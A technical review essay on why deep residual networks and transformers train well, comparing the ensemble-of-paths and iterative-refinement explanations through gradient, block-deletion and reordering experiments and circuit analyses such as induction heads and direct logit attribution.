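
The exponential decay occurs only if each f passes back a much weaker gradient than it receives. In *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, De and Smith (2020) attribute this weakening to normalization. They track the variance of the signal, a measure of its squared size, through a network with random initial weights.

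Without normalization, f produces a signal with the same variance as its input. Adding that signal to the input doubles the variance at every block, with f and the skip connection contributing equally. With batch normalization inside f, the output of f has a variance of about 1 whatever the block receives. The variance on the main route then grows by 1 per block and is about ℓ at the input to block ℓ. f contributes 1/(ℓ + 1) of the variance in that block's output, which is half for the first block, a tenth for the ninth and less than 2% for the 54th. Deep blocks therefore start out close to the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

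Normalization shrinks both the signal inside f and the gradient that returns through f by a factor of √ℓ. The average of 1/√ℓ over 54 blocks is about 0.25, which matches the rate in the table above. The match may be a coincidence, because Veit and colleagues measured a trained network and the calculation describes an untrained one.

To test the explanation, De and Smith removed normalization and multiplied each f by a learnable number α, a method they call SkipInit. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of learning rates and reported the best average test accuracy (in percent), where d is the number of blocks:

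| Method | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 93.5 | 94.7 | 94.6 |
| α starts at 1 | 93.0 | failed | failed |
| α starts at 1/√d | 93.0 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| α starts at 0 | 93.3 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Block output divided by √2 | 92.4 | 88.9 | failed |

The control in the last row divides each block's output by √2, which stops the variance from growing but leaves f and the skip connection equally strong. The deepest network still failed, so a stable signal was not sufficient. The deep networks trained well when f began much weaker than the skip connection.

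When α starts at 0, every Jacobian is initially zero, so gradient crosses the network only along the path that skips every block. A 1,000-layer network initialized this way still reached 94.3%. De and Smith note that Veit and colleagues had observed that short paths dominate but had not identified the cause.

### Deep networks without skip connections

One objection to this account is that very deep networks can be trained without skip connections. The only path through such a network passes through every layer, so short paths are not always necessary for training deep networks.

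The main technique De and Smith discuss is orthogonal initialization. Each initial weight matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing the input's length, and the nonlinear function is tanh, which barely alters small inputs. The whole stack of layers then starts out as approximately one rotation, so a gradient can pass through it without shrinking. De and Smith cite a 2018 paper by Lechao Xiao and colleagues on training plain convolutional networks with 10,000 layers.

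De and Smith wrote in 2020 that no other initialization could train deep networks without skip connections. The technique does not work with ReLU, which is not close to linear around zero. Everett cites 2023 work in which Bobby He and colleagues trained deep transformers without skip connections or normalization.

The objection refutes the claim that deep training always needs short paths, but it is compatible with the narrower claim that short paths let gradients through when the layers themselves weaken them, as layers with ReLU and ordinary random weights usually do. De and Smith also point out that in both solutions, each layer initially does little more than pass its input on, apart from rotating it in the orthogonal case.

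He and colleagues found that their plain networks trained badly even though the gradients had not vanished. Everett's analysis suggests this may be because a gradient can keep its size but lose most of its directions. A Jacobian stretches some directions more than others, and its effective rank is roughly the number of directions that survive. (Formally, it is the exponential of the entropy of the stretching factors after they are scaled to sum to 1.) Multiplying the Jacobians of many layers together tends to leave a few dominant directions. A skip connection counteracts this by adding the identity matrix I, which preserves every direction.

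Everett compared effective rank at initialization with test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Pre-normalization networks kept an effective rank above 20% of their width and trained at every depth and weight scale in the experiment. In the deepest post-normalization networks with large initial weights, the effective rank fell to 1–2% of the width and accuracy dropped to chance. Everett calls CIFAR-10 a coarse test because even shallow networks do well on it.

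### Gradient paths in transformers

Pre-normalization has much the same effect in a transformer as batch normalization in De and Smith's analysis. According to Everett, the strength of the ℓth block relative to its skip connection, before training, falls in proportion to 1/√ℓ. Post-normalization rescales the main route after every addition, so this ratio stays constant and the deep blocks remain strong. The effective rank also collapsed under post-normalization.

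Everett examined the MLPs of two models from GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model family. The Jacobians of different blocks pointed in unrelated directions before training, but afterward their average cosine similarity was 0.18 in the small model and 0.15 in the medium one. The combined size of all the one-block paths was respectively 1.78 and 2.23 times what unrelated directions would give, while full alignment would have given 3.26 and 4.59 times. Trained transformers thus seem to fall between the last two columns of the ten-block table. The measurements cover a single prompt and leave out the Jacobians of the attention sublayers. Everett also found that the residual stream grows faster with depth after training, which weakens the late blocks further.

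Fagnou and colleagues trained a small 12-layer GPT-2-style model with their shortened gradients, counting attention and the MLP as separate blocks. With too few iterations, the model learned smoothly and at the same speed but settled at a higher loss, so longer gradient paths seem to have improved the final model. Transformer layers tended to learn to cancel part of their skip connection, so Fagnou and colleagues adjusted what they counted as the skip route. As a result, their k does not exactly match path length for these models.

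They also tracked how the balance changes during training. Reproducing the true gradient generally took more iterations later in training, which they had expected to see if layers gradually begin to use one another's features. The transformer changed least. In every model, the path with no blocks in between still contributed heavily at the end of training.

*Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) describes a related progression in token embeddings. It splits the gradient of an embedding into parts that depend on the token alone, on the token and one other token, and so on. When the initial weights are very small, the parts that involve more tokens contain more small factors, so they have little influence at first but catch up as the weights grow. Similarly, the contribution of a long path is a product of many factors that starts small and can become important later, although path length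 is not the same as the number of tokens.

### Gradient paths and the trained network's computation

The gradient describes how the output responds to a very small change. A block can depend completely on an earlier one without responding to small changes in it, so a trained network may compute its answers along long paths even though short paths make training easier.

A path can carry no gradient even when the output depends on it. For example, suppose a network has input x₀ = 0 and two residual blocks, with f₁(x) = x + 1 and f₂(x) = min(1, max(0, 2x)). Each block adds 1, so the second block receives 1 and the output is 2. At that input f₂ has reached its upper limit, so its derivative is 0 and the path through both blocks carries no gradient. Deleting the first block still reduces the second block's contribution from 1 to 0. Attention can behave the same way when nearly all of its weight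 is already on one token.

Blocks can still learn to compose when the gradient reaches each one only through skip connections, as it does with zero iterations of the method of Fagnou and colleagues. The second block receives the first block's result in the forward pass, and its weights can learn to use it. But the first block learns only to improve the final output directly, since it receives no gradient for making its result useful to the second.

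Everett calls a network whose gradient goes entirely through the skip connections a pure ensemble, in which the layers cannot learn to compose. In less extreme cases, Everett suggests, composition could start between neighboring layers and gradually extend to others, without any gradient having to cross many blocks.

A small gradient can also have a large effect on what a network learns. Everett cites 2024 experiments in which Zhongwang Zhang and colleagues varied the scale of a transformer's initial weights. The models that started below the usual scale, where the residual blocks are weakest, were the ones that learned to compose functions instead of memorizing the answers.

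## Deleting and reordering blocks in image networks

To test whether later blocks need the outputs of earlier ones, deleting trained blocks is more direct than measuring gradients. A block that depends on an earlier one should fail when the earlier one is removed. Veit and colleagues found that deletion caused only mild damage, which is consistent with both ensemble averaging and iterative refinement. Distinguishing between the two requires finer details, such as which blocks matter most and whether their order matters.

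### The 2016 lesion study

Veit and colleagues tested a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10 and a 200-layer one with 66 blocks on ImageNet. Their control was a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without skip connections. They gave every VGG layer the same number of channels (each a map of where one feature appears in the image) so that they could remove any layer without a mismatch in size. They did not train any of the networks to cope with missing layers.

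Removing any single layer from the VGG network raised its error to about 90%, the level of random guessing. Deleting a single block from the 110-layer residual network made no noticeable difference, except that error rose modestly when the block was one of the few downsampling blocks, which shrink the image. The ImageNet network behaved similarly, with larger effects at the downsampling blocks. Training with stochastic depth added only a little resilience, mostly at those same blocks.

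The two CIFAR-10 networks differ in depth as well as in skip connections. The VGG network has 15 layers and the residual network has 54 blocks, so deleting one layer removes a larger share of the network than deleting one block. This could account for some of the difference in their results.

Deleting more blocks at random raised the error smoothly. With 10 of the 54 blocks gone, the error was about 20%, more than three times the intact network's 6.1%, though Veit and colleagues call this damage slight. With 20 gone, performance dropped severely. They saw the smooth rise as a sign of ensemble-like behavior, because an ensemble's accuracy also changes smoothly with the number of members.

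They then swapped random pairs of blocks that work on maps of the same size, leaving the downsampling blocks in place. This destroys some paths and creates others that the network never used in training. To measure the disorder they used Kendall's tau, which compares the new order with the old one pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the original order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

A network with its blocks in the original order has a τ of 1, and one with the order fully reversed has a τ of −1. Swapping two neighbors in a stack of three blocks reverses one of the three pairs and leaves two in order, so τ is (2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33. The error again rose smoothly as τ fell.

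However, these swaps only reorder blocks within a stage, where all blocks work on feature maps of the same size. The 110-layer network has three stages of 18 blocks, so 972 of its 1,431 pairs of blocks lie in different stages and always keep their order. Even a completely random order within each stage would leave τ at about 0.7 on average. The experiment therefore shows that blocks tolerate some reordering within a stage, but it doesn't test moving a block to another stage.

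### Why downsampling blocks matter more

The three stages of the 110-layer network process maps of 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 pixels, with 16, 32 and 64 channels respectively. Deleting a block that begins a new stage removes f, but the skip connection still converts the signal to the new size.

Most blocks receive a sum of contributions from several earlier blocks in the same format, so deleting one block removes only one contribution among many. At the start of a stage, only the converted signal and the output of f are in the new format, and all later blocks in the stage were trained to use their sum. This probably explains why deleting the first block of a stage does more damage.

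Each block lies on exactly half of the 2ⁿ paths, so deleting any single block removes the same number of paths. The number of paths lost therefore cannot explain why some deletions do more damage than others.

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, found a similar pattern with a different intervention. They reset one layer or block of a trained network to its random weights from before training and left the rest unchanged. In VGG networks, the sensitive layers were the early ones. In residual networks, the sensitive blocks were spread throughout the network, and each stage behaved somewhat like a small VGG network, most sensitive at its beginning.

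### Counting the surviving paths

Veit and colleagues explain the mild damage by arguing that deletion mostly removes long paths, which matter little. A path survives only if all of its blocks survive. If d of n blocks are gone, the fraction of paths of length x that remain is

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

where C(n, x) is the binomial coefficient. For 54 blocks, the formula gives:

| Path length | 1 block deleted | 10 blocks deleted | 20 blocks deleted |
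|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 81% | 63% |
| 5 | 91% | 34% | 8.8% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| 27 | 50% | 0.04% | 0.0000003% |

Deleting blocks removes long paths fastest, but it also removes most of the paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which Veit and colleagues had identified as the effective ones. After 10 deletions, about 2% of these remain. If a path's weight is multiplied by a quarter for every block it goes through, which roughly reproduces the measured gradients, the remaining paths have 1.25⁴⁴/1.25⁵⁴, or about 11%, of the original total weight.

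Veit and colleagues note that many effective paths are still valid after 10 deletions. This is true in absolute terms, since about 1.5 trillion of some 80 trillion remain. If these paths were independent members of an ensemble, losing the others would make no measurable difference. By the same reasoning, 20 deletions should also be harmless, because nearly ten billion effective paths would survive. But the network failed badly after 20 deletions, so the number of valid paths does not explain the error.

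The calculation fits their explanation better if the important paths are shorter than they estimated, as Everett's analysis of cancellation suggests. About 53% of paths of length 3 survive 10 deletions, and 24% survive 20.

It is more realistic to count each block as one member of an ensemble. Nonlinear blocks do not split into separate paths, so *Wider or Deeper* (Wu, Shen and van den Hengel, 2016) describes a residual network as an ensemble whose size grows linearly with the number of blocks.

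This linear version has the opposite problem, because it seems to predict too small a rise in error. When members make unrelated errors, the variance of their average is inversely proportional to their number. Going from 54 members to 44 would raise that variance by 23%, and going to 34 would raise it by 59%. Variance does not translate directly into classification error, but the error tripled after 10 deletions, which is more than simple averaging would suggest. Deleting a block also changes the inputs of all later blocks, whereas removing a member of an ordinary ensemble leaves the other members' inputs unchanged.

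### Replacing depth with parallel blocks

If a residual network works like an ensemble, a shallow network with many functions side by side should do as well as a deep one. Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, tested this with blocks that add the outputs of k functions instead of one:

y = x + g₁(x) + g₂(x) + … + gₖ(x)

All the functions in a block receive the same input, so none can use another's result. The networks below each have about 1.7 million parameters:

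| Network | Layers | Functions per block | CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original residual network | 110 | 1 | 6.61% |
| Residual network with pre-activation | 110 | 1 | 6.37% |
| Multi-residual network | 14 | 10 | 6.42% |
| Multi-residual network | 8 | 23 | 7.37% |

The 14-layer network has only six blocks in sequence, so CIFAR-10 evidently does not require 54 dependent steps. But the table's figures for the 110-layer networks come from earlier papers. When Abdi and Nahavandi trained the pre-activation version themselves, its median error over five runs was 6.02%, 0.4 percentage points lower than the 14-layer network's.

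The results also don't show that the number of paths matters. A block with k parallel functions has k + 1 routes through it, because a signal can't pass through two functions that run side by side. Backpropagation accordingly multiplies by 1 + g₁′ + … + gₖ′ at each block. Abdi and Nahavandi instead count 2ᵏⁿ paths through n blocks, which includes paths through several functions of the same block. With k + 1 routes per block, the 14-layer network has 11⁶, or about 1.8 million, paths. The 110-layer network has 18 quadrillion, about ten billion times as many, yet the two reach similar accuracy.

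Depth still mattered in the smaller networks. An 8-layer network with four functions per block had an error of 9.28%, compared with 7.75% for a 24-layer residual network of the same size. At 20 layers, the wide version nearly matched a 68-layer network (6.31% against 6.27%), and at 30 layers it slightly beat the 110-layer one (5.89% against 6.02%). On ImageNet, an 18-layer network with twice as many functions per block did worse than a 34-layer network, while a 101-layer one did slightly better than a 200-layer network.

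Wu and colleagues built a network with 17 blocks, matching the upper end of the effective range that Veit and colleagues had measured. They reported that this wider, shallower network outperformed a 200-layer network on ImageNet. They did not go much shallower because they considered sufficient depth vital for learning good features.

These experiments show how much sequential depth a task needs when a network is wide enough, but not how a trained 110-layer network uses its blocks, because training can give parallel functions different roles from sequential ones.

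### Iterative refinement as a rival explanation

In the ensemble interpretation, each shallow network inside the residual network uses a different subset of blocks, so a block's inputs vary from one subset to another. Greff and colleagues objected that this interpretation doesn't explain how a block can work with such varied inputs. They proposed that it can because all blocks in a stage refine estimates of the same features, without changing what each feature stands for.

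On this account, deleting a block gives the next one a slightly worse estimate of the same features. Blocks within a stage can be reordered to some extent because they share one representation. The first block of a stage matters more because it introduces a new representation, which the later blocks refine.

Greff and colleagues also express the idea mathematically. Let aₖ be the value of a feature after block k, and A the value toward which the stage converges. If every block estimates the same feature without bias, aₖ − A averages zero over all images, and so does the correction that each block adds. They checked this on 5,000 ImageNet images with a 50-layer network. The average error was close to zero in the first three stages, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. The fourth stage, which has three blocks, underestimated the values.

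This is weak support, because other kinds of network could pass the same test. Greff and colleagues note that batch normalization already makes a zero average likely. A is unknown, and its natural substitute is the output of a stage's last block. The distance to that output tends to shrink as fewer corrections remain, even if the corrections are random.

A visualization by Chu, Yang and Tadinada follows one filter through three blocks of a stage, showing the nine image patches that activate it most in each block. In the first block, three patches show light sources and six show reflected highlights. In later blocks, eight of the nine show highlights. The filter seems to keep responding to the same kind of feature while becoming more selective.

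Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, defined refinement in terms of the loss L. If h is the signal entering a block and f(h) is a small correction, then

L(h + f(h)) ≈ L(h) + f(h) · ∂L/∂h

The last term is negative when the correction points against the gradient of the loss with respect to h. Training therefore encourages each block to take a step like gradient descent on the signal for the current image instead of on the weights.

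They measured the cosine between each block's correction and this gradient in four network designs. The cosine was negative in every block and more negative in later ones, but in the last block of a 110-layer network it was only about −0.1. That is far from the −1 of a pure gradient step, but about six times the typical size of the cosine between two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of that network's final stage.

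When Jastrzębski and colleagues attached the final classifier after each block of the last stage, accuracy rose very gradually from block to block. They then looked at borderline images, where a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the prediction to or from the correct class. The next block corrected a sizable share of these, but the loss rose on images that the network already classified correctly.

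### Repeating and sharing blocks

If the last blocks refine an estimate by similar steps, repeating one of them should refine it further. Jastrzębski and colleagues ran the last block of a trained 110-layer network for 20 extra steps, scaling down its output to keep the signal from exploding. Accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but only about 51 of the 10,000 test images were borderline, so the gain was about five images. With the extra steps, the loss fell on the training set but rose on the test set.

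They also trained networks in which the later blocks of each stage shared weights. Sharing alone worked badly because applying the same weights repeatedly made the signals and gradients explode. Giving each repetition its own batch normalization fixed this. On CIFAR-10, the shared 110-layer network then had an error of 6.62%, compared with 6.99% for an ordinary 38-layer network with about as many parameters and 6.13% for an ordinary 110-layer network.

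Sharing weights brought no such benefit on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The shared network's error was 29.94%, compared with 29.66% for the 38-layer network and 27.54% for the ordinary 110-layer network. So, at least on this harder task, separate weights let later blocks do something that repeating one step cannot.

### Which results separate the explanations

Both explanations predict that single deletions do little and that damage grows smoothly with the number of deletions. The multi-residual results also fit both, since a task that needs few refinement steps does not need a deep network. Jastrzębski and colleagues point out that the negative cosines, which seem to support refinement directly, also resemble gradient boosting, a method that builds an ensemble by adding members that each reduce the error of the current total.

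Reordering blocks is a better test than deleting them for telling averaging from refinement. A sum of independent members is the same in any order, so the rise in error after shuffling counts against pure averaging. The refinement account allows for moderate damage, because a late block may have learned to correct an estimate that is already good. Greff and colleagues acknowledge that a network could learn to depend on a specific order of refinements, so a moderate rise in error after shuffling can't easily refute the refinement account.

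The unequal importance of blocks is also better explained by refinement within stages than by averaging across the whole network. Jastrzębski and colleagues studied four designs. In the two with no convolution on the skip route between blocks, the first block added a correction up to twice as large as its input, and deleting one of the first few blocks was catastrophic. In the two with such convolutions, no single deletion had a drastic effect. They conclude that some part of the network has to build a new representation. Early blocks do this if the skip route cannot, and later blocks then refine the result.

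Composition means building a new representation that later blocks rely on. The experiments therefore suggest that composition happens at the start of a network or stage and refinement happens after it, even in the image classifiers that seemed to show the most redundancy.

### Harder tasks leave fewer spare blocks

CIFAR-10 may make deep networks look more redundant than they usually are. Zhang and colleagues reset single blocks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and also trained networks that had only the first block of each stage. The table gives error rates, with the reset figures averaged over all blocks except the first in each stage:

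| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 50 layers, intact | 8.40% | 34.74% |
| 50 layers, one block reset | 9.77% | 38.54% |
| 152 layers, intact | 8.54% | 31.74% |
| 152 layers, one block reset | 8.74% | 32.42% |
| First block of each stage only | 9.23% | 41.50% |

All the other blocks of the 152-layer network together reduced the error by 0.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by almost ten on ImageNet. A single reset also did less damage in the deeper network on both tasks, which supports the suspicion that depth contributed to the 2016 contrast between the VGG and residual networks. In an 18-layer residual network, many blocks that were insensitive on CIFAR-10 were sensitive on ImageNet.

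Blocks that seem dispensable one at a time may still be needed as a group. Zhang and colleagues found the layers of a 152-layer CIFAR-10 network that could each be reset alone with little effect. When they reset all of these layers at once, the network performed poorly. Resetting a different selection of about half the layers did much less damage.

Experiments on highway networks had already shown that the effect of removing a layer depends on the task. Srivastava and colleagues disabled one layer at a time in 50-layer highway networks by closing its transform gates. On handwritten digits, removing an early layer raised the error significantly, while removing any one of layers 15 to 45 had little effect. On CIFAR-100, removing any one of roughly the first 40 layers hurt performance.

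### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each as a token. It adds a classification token, whose final vector determines the predicted class. The signal keeps the same size throughout, so the network has no downsampling blocks to complicate deletion.

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) reports that removing any single layer, attention sublayer or MLP had little effect, except in the first layer. This resembles the result for residual networks without convolutions on their skip connections, where the first block had to build the representation. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports a similar result for a language model.

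Accuracy declined gradually as more layers were removed, and it declined faster in smaller models. Models pre-trained on larger image collections were less robust to deletion than those trained only on ImageNet. The paper suggests that the models with more pre-training data may use more of their capacity, which is consistent with the effect of task difficulty in convolutional networks. Removing attention sublayers reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of MLPs, apparently the reverse of the pattern in language models.

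The same study found that the vectors for image patches changed little in the late layers, while the classification token changed rapidly. Blocking attention between patches significantly reduced accuracy at the beginning of the network but had little effect at the end. Early layers thus seem to exchange information between patches, and late layers to collect it for the classification, so a late layer can depend on the early ones even if deleting it does no harm.

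Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2024), in *LayerShuffle*, put the layers of vision transformers into a random order. A standard model's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.61% to below 1%, which shows that the order of blocks can matter in a trained residual network. This test is much harsher than the 2016 swaps because it can move any layer, including the crucial first one, to any depth.

After further training with a new random layer order for every batch, the model tolerated reordering much better, reaching 62.77% accuracy in random order and 75.22% in the original order. Freiberger and colleagues found that the layers of these models changed their output according to their position. Giving each layer its position raised the random-order accuracy only to 63.61%, so the layers' input apparently already contained most of the information they needed.

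## Reading a transformer's output as a sum of contributions

Deleting a block shows how much a network depends on it, but not what the block contributes to the answer. In a transformer, researchers can calculate part of that contribution directly, because the logits come from a sum of the embedding and every sublayer's output. Elhage and colleagues extended the calculation to complete paths from input tokens to logits. They studied small transformers without MLPs and omitted biases and normalization from their formulas, which left almost everything linear.

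### Zero layers and one layer

A transformer with no layers looks up the current token's embedding and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix:

logits = U E t

Here t is a list with a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary, E is the embedding matrix, and U is the unembedding matrix. This model has no access to earlier tokens, so it can at best learn bigram statistics, or how often one token follows another. The same term appears in the expansion of every larger transformer as the path that skips all the layers. Elhage and colleagues found that this term often captures pairs that no general grammatical rule predicts, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

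Adding one attention layer adds one group of terms per head. At the current position, a head computes a vector called a query. At that position and every earlier one, it also computes a key and a value. The dot product of the query with a key gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then adds up the values according to these weights and multiplies the result by its output matrix. The logits become

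logits = U E t + Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕⱼ U Mₕ E tⱼ

where tⱼ is the token at position j, Aₕⱼ is the weight that head h gives to that position, and Mₕ is the product of the head's value and output matrices. The queries and keys determine where information comes from, and Mₕ determines what it does to the logits. If the weights Aₕⱼ are fixed at the values from a normal run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

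Each term in the double sum links an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call such a pattern a skip-trigram, because other tokens can come between the first two. For example, a head can use an earlier "keep" to raise the logit for "mind" after "in" and for "bay" after "at". But the head stores the link between "keep" and the current token separately from the link between "keep" and the next token, so it also raises the logit for "bay" after "in" and for "mind" after "at". An observer can predict these errors from the weights alone.

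In one model, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied, raising the logits of the tokens they attended to. The skip-trigram description is incomplete because the softmax makes the attention weight on one token depend on all the other tokens in the context. Even so, a one-layer model is the clearest case of a transformer acting as an ensemble, because none of its heads uses another's output.

### Virtual weights

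A virtual weight measures how strongly one layer's output feeds directly into a later layer through the residual stream. It is the product of the earlier layer's output matrix and the later layer's input matrix. Suppose an early neuron adds 2, 0 and 1 to the entries of a three-entry residual stream, and a neuron many layers later multiplies those entries by 1, 5 and −1. The virtual weight between them is 2 × 1 + 0 × 5 + 1 × (−1) = 1.

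A virtual weight does not account for cancellation by the layers in between. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons erase earlier contributions to free up space in the residual stream.

A large virtual weight can also be an accident. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer with an MLP and wrote out the virtual weights between its tokens, positions, MLP features and logits. This expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. The largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" to the logits favors "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. This is probably because the model represents 4,096 tokens in a stream of only 256 dimensions, so their directions overlap and unrelated tokens become connected.

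Turner and colleagues measured how much each virtual weight changed the model's predictions on real text. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, from about 3.33 at the end of training. Removing the smallest 70% instead did much more damage. Looking for important connections by picking out the largest virtual weights can therefore miss the ones the model relies on.

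### Two layers and the induction head

A head in the second layer can use a first-layer head's output in three ways. In Q-composition the output affects the later head's queries, in K-composition its keys, and in V-composition its values. The first two change where the later head attends, and the third changes what information it moves.

Elhage and colleagues found that their small two-layer models used composition mainly to build induction heads. An induction head continues a sequence that has appeared before. Suppose that a model splits the name "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", that the name has appeared once, and that the model has just reached a second "D". The circuit predicts "urs" in four steps:

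1. At the first "urs", a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and adds the information that this token was "D".
2. At the second "D", the induction head in the second layer forms a query that searches for positions preceded by "D".
3. The key at the first "urs" contains the information from step 1, so it matches the query, and the induction head attends there.
4. The induction head copies "urs", raising its logit as the next token.

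A single attention layer cannot do this. Its keys are computed from the embeddings alone, so the key at "urs" contains no information about the token before it. A one-layer head can learn that "urs" tends to follow "D", but only if the pair was common in training. Induction heads also work on repeated sequences of random tokens, where such statistics don't help. Elhage and colleagues confirmed this with a random sequence repeated three times.

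The circuit is strong evidence for composition, since its second step is useless without the first, but its original description was somewhat too simple. Chris Olah, a co-author of the paper, later reported that a software bug had distorted the diagram of connections between heads. The corrected diagram shows more composition, and two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

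Later work has found two-layer circuits in which the MLPs also matter. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. When the set was large, the models formed an induction circuit that estimated the next state from earlier transitions in the sequence. When the set was small, they eventually memorized the chains. The memorization circuit represents which chain produced the sequence, pools information across positions, and uses the result to retrieve that chain's transition probabilities. It needs the attention sublayer and the MLP in both layers.

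### How much composed heads contribute

The logits of a two-layer attention-only model with 12 heads per layer are a sum of terms from one direct path, 24 paths through a single head, and 144 paths through a head in each layer. The paths through two heads represent V-composition. Elhage and colleagues call each such pair of heads a virtual attention head, because moving information twice amounts to moving it once with a combined attention pattern.

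They measured the importance of each group by running the model several times. The first run is normal and records all the attention patterns, which then stay fixed. In the second run, the heads compute their outputs but add nothing to the stream, so the loss reflects the direct path alone. In the third run, the stream receives the heads' outputs from the second run, which were computed from the embeddings alone. This adds the paths through one head. Repeating the step adds the paths through two heads, and the difference in loss between successive runs gives the marginal effect of each group.

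The paths through two heads had only a small effect. Elhage and colleagues concluded that anyone analyzing this model should focus on the direct path and the individual heads, especially those in the second layer.

A short path to the output can be the last step of a longer computation, so the test does not show that the model is a collection of independent one-step computations. Because the test holds attention patterns fixed, it measures only V-composition, whereas the induction heads depend on K-composition. The logit expansion counts an induction head as a path through a single head, even though its attention pattern depends on a first-layer head.

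The finding may not extend to larger models either. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of layers. A model with 48 layers of 12 heads has 576 heads but about 162,000 pairs of heads in different layers. Elhage and colleagues speculated that virtual heads matter more in such models, since they could perform tasks too small to justify a whole head. The expansion also cannot pass through the nonlinear MLPs, which hold about two thirds of an ordinary transformer's parameters.

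### Why attention collapses without skip connections

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) derived the same path structure in *Attention Is Not All You Need*, a study of what attention layers can do on their own. They proved that if a transformer has no skip connections or MLPs, its token vectors rapidly become identical as depth increases. This is called rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are all the same has rank one.

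The collapse occurs because attention takes averages. Suppose two tokens have the values 0 and 1, and each gives three quarters of its weight to itself and one quarter to the other. After one layer the values are 0.25 and 0.75, so the difference has halved. With fixed weights it would halve again at every layer, but as the tokens become more alike, so do their attention scores, which makes the averages more even and the difference shrink faster. Dong and colleagues' bound on the remaining difference is roughly cubed at each layer. Leaving out the constants, a bound of 0.5 becomes 0.125, then 0.002, then less than 0.00000001. The proof assumes that the weight matrices are not too large.

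Skip connections prevent the collapse because the path that skips every layer carries the original vectors through unchanged. MLPs can slow the collapse by moving similar vectors apart. Dong and colleagues found that removing the skip connections from pretrained models such as BERT made the token vectors converge quickly.

Dong and colleagues also trained small attention networks with skip connections to memorize sequences, sort numbers and find which points in a set lie on its outer boundary. They then tested paths of different lengths separately. The shortest paths retained much of the networks' accuracy, while the long ones did little better than guessing. They took this as a sign that such networks behave like ensembles of shallow networks.

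These path tests have a limitation similar to the one in the two-layer experiment. The path formula treats the attention patterns as given, although each pattern depends on everything the earlier layers computed. The results show that information rarely reaches the output by being averaged through many layers in a row, but not how many layers the network needs to compute the attention patterns.

### Direct logit attribution

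In a large model, analysts usually calculate how much each component's output adds to a token's logit without passing through any later layer, which is simpler than expanding all the paths. This amount is the component's direct effect, and calculating it is called direct logit attribution. In *Direct logit attribution*, Wendler (2024) writes a component's full influence as the sum of this direct effect and an indirect effect that passes through the later layers.

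As an example, take a model with a two-dimensional residual stream, one attention sublayer and one MLP. It has to choose between "Rome" and "Paris", whose unembedding vectors are (2, 1) and (1, 3). The embedding is (1, 2), attention adds (5, 0), and the MLP adds (1, −1), so the final stream is (7, 1). Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. For (7, 1) this is √((49 + 1)/2) = 5. Each contribution is the dot product of the component's output with the token's unembedding vector, divided by 5:

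| Component | Output | "Rome" | "Paris" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 2) | 0.8 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Attention | (5, 0) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MLP | (1, −1) | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | (7, 1) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Attention contributes most to the choice of "Rome". The difference column matters more than the individual logits because only differences between logits affect the probabilities.

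The total is exact only because the calculation uses the scale of 5 from the complete run. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes the logits of pre-normalization models this way, multiplying the final scale into each term. But the scale depends on all the terms. Removing the attention output while leaving the others unchanged gives a stream of (2, 1) and a scale of about 1.58. The logit for "Rome" then rises from 3.0 to 3.16, even though the table gives attention a contribution of 2.0. The logit for "Paris" also rises to 3.16, so the preference for "Rome" disappears, as the difference column predicts.

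In a real model, removing the attention output would also change the MLP's input and therefore its output. Later components sometimes make up for part of the removed contribution, which is called self-repair. Direct logit attribution doesn't account for either effect.

Kamigaito and colleagues treat a transformer's components as members of an ensemble, since dividing the sum by the number of terms turns it into an average without changing which token scores highest. As with the unraveled view, the algebra alone is no evidence that the members work independently.

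Turner and colleagues give a real example of contributions that work only in combination. Their one-layer model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", but none of its three paths ranks "E" first. The direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". "E" has the highest total because it is the only token that scores fairly high on all three paths.

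Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, use direct logit attribution to find the heads that retrieve an answer from a long text when the task is not simply to copy a word. In their example, the text links a person called Yuki to the Eiffel Tower, and the answer is "Yuki". One head gives 30% of its attention to "Eiffel Tower" but contributes almost nothing to the logit for "Yuki", while another gives it 8% and contributes 1.3, so choosing heads by attention weight alone would pick out the wrong one.

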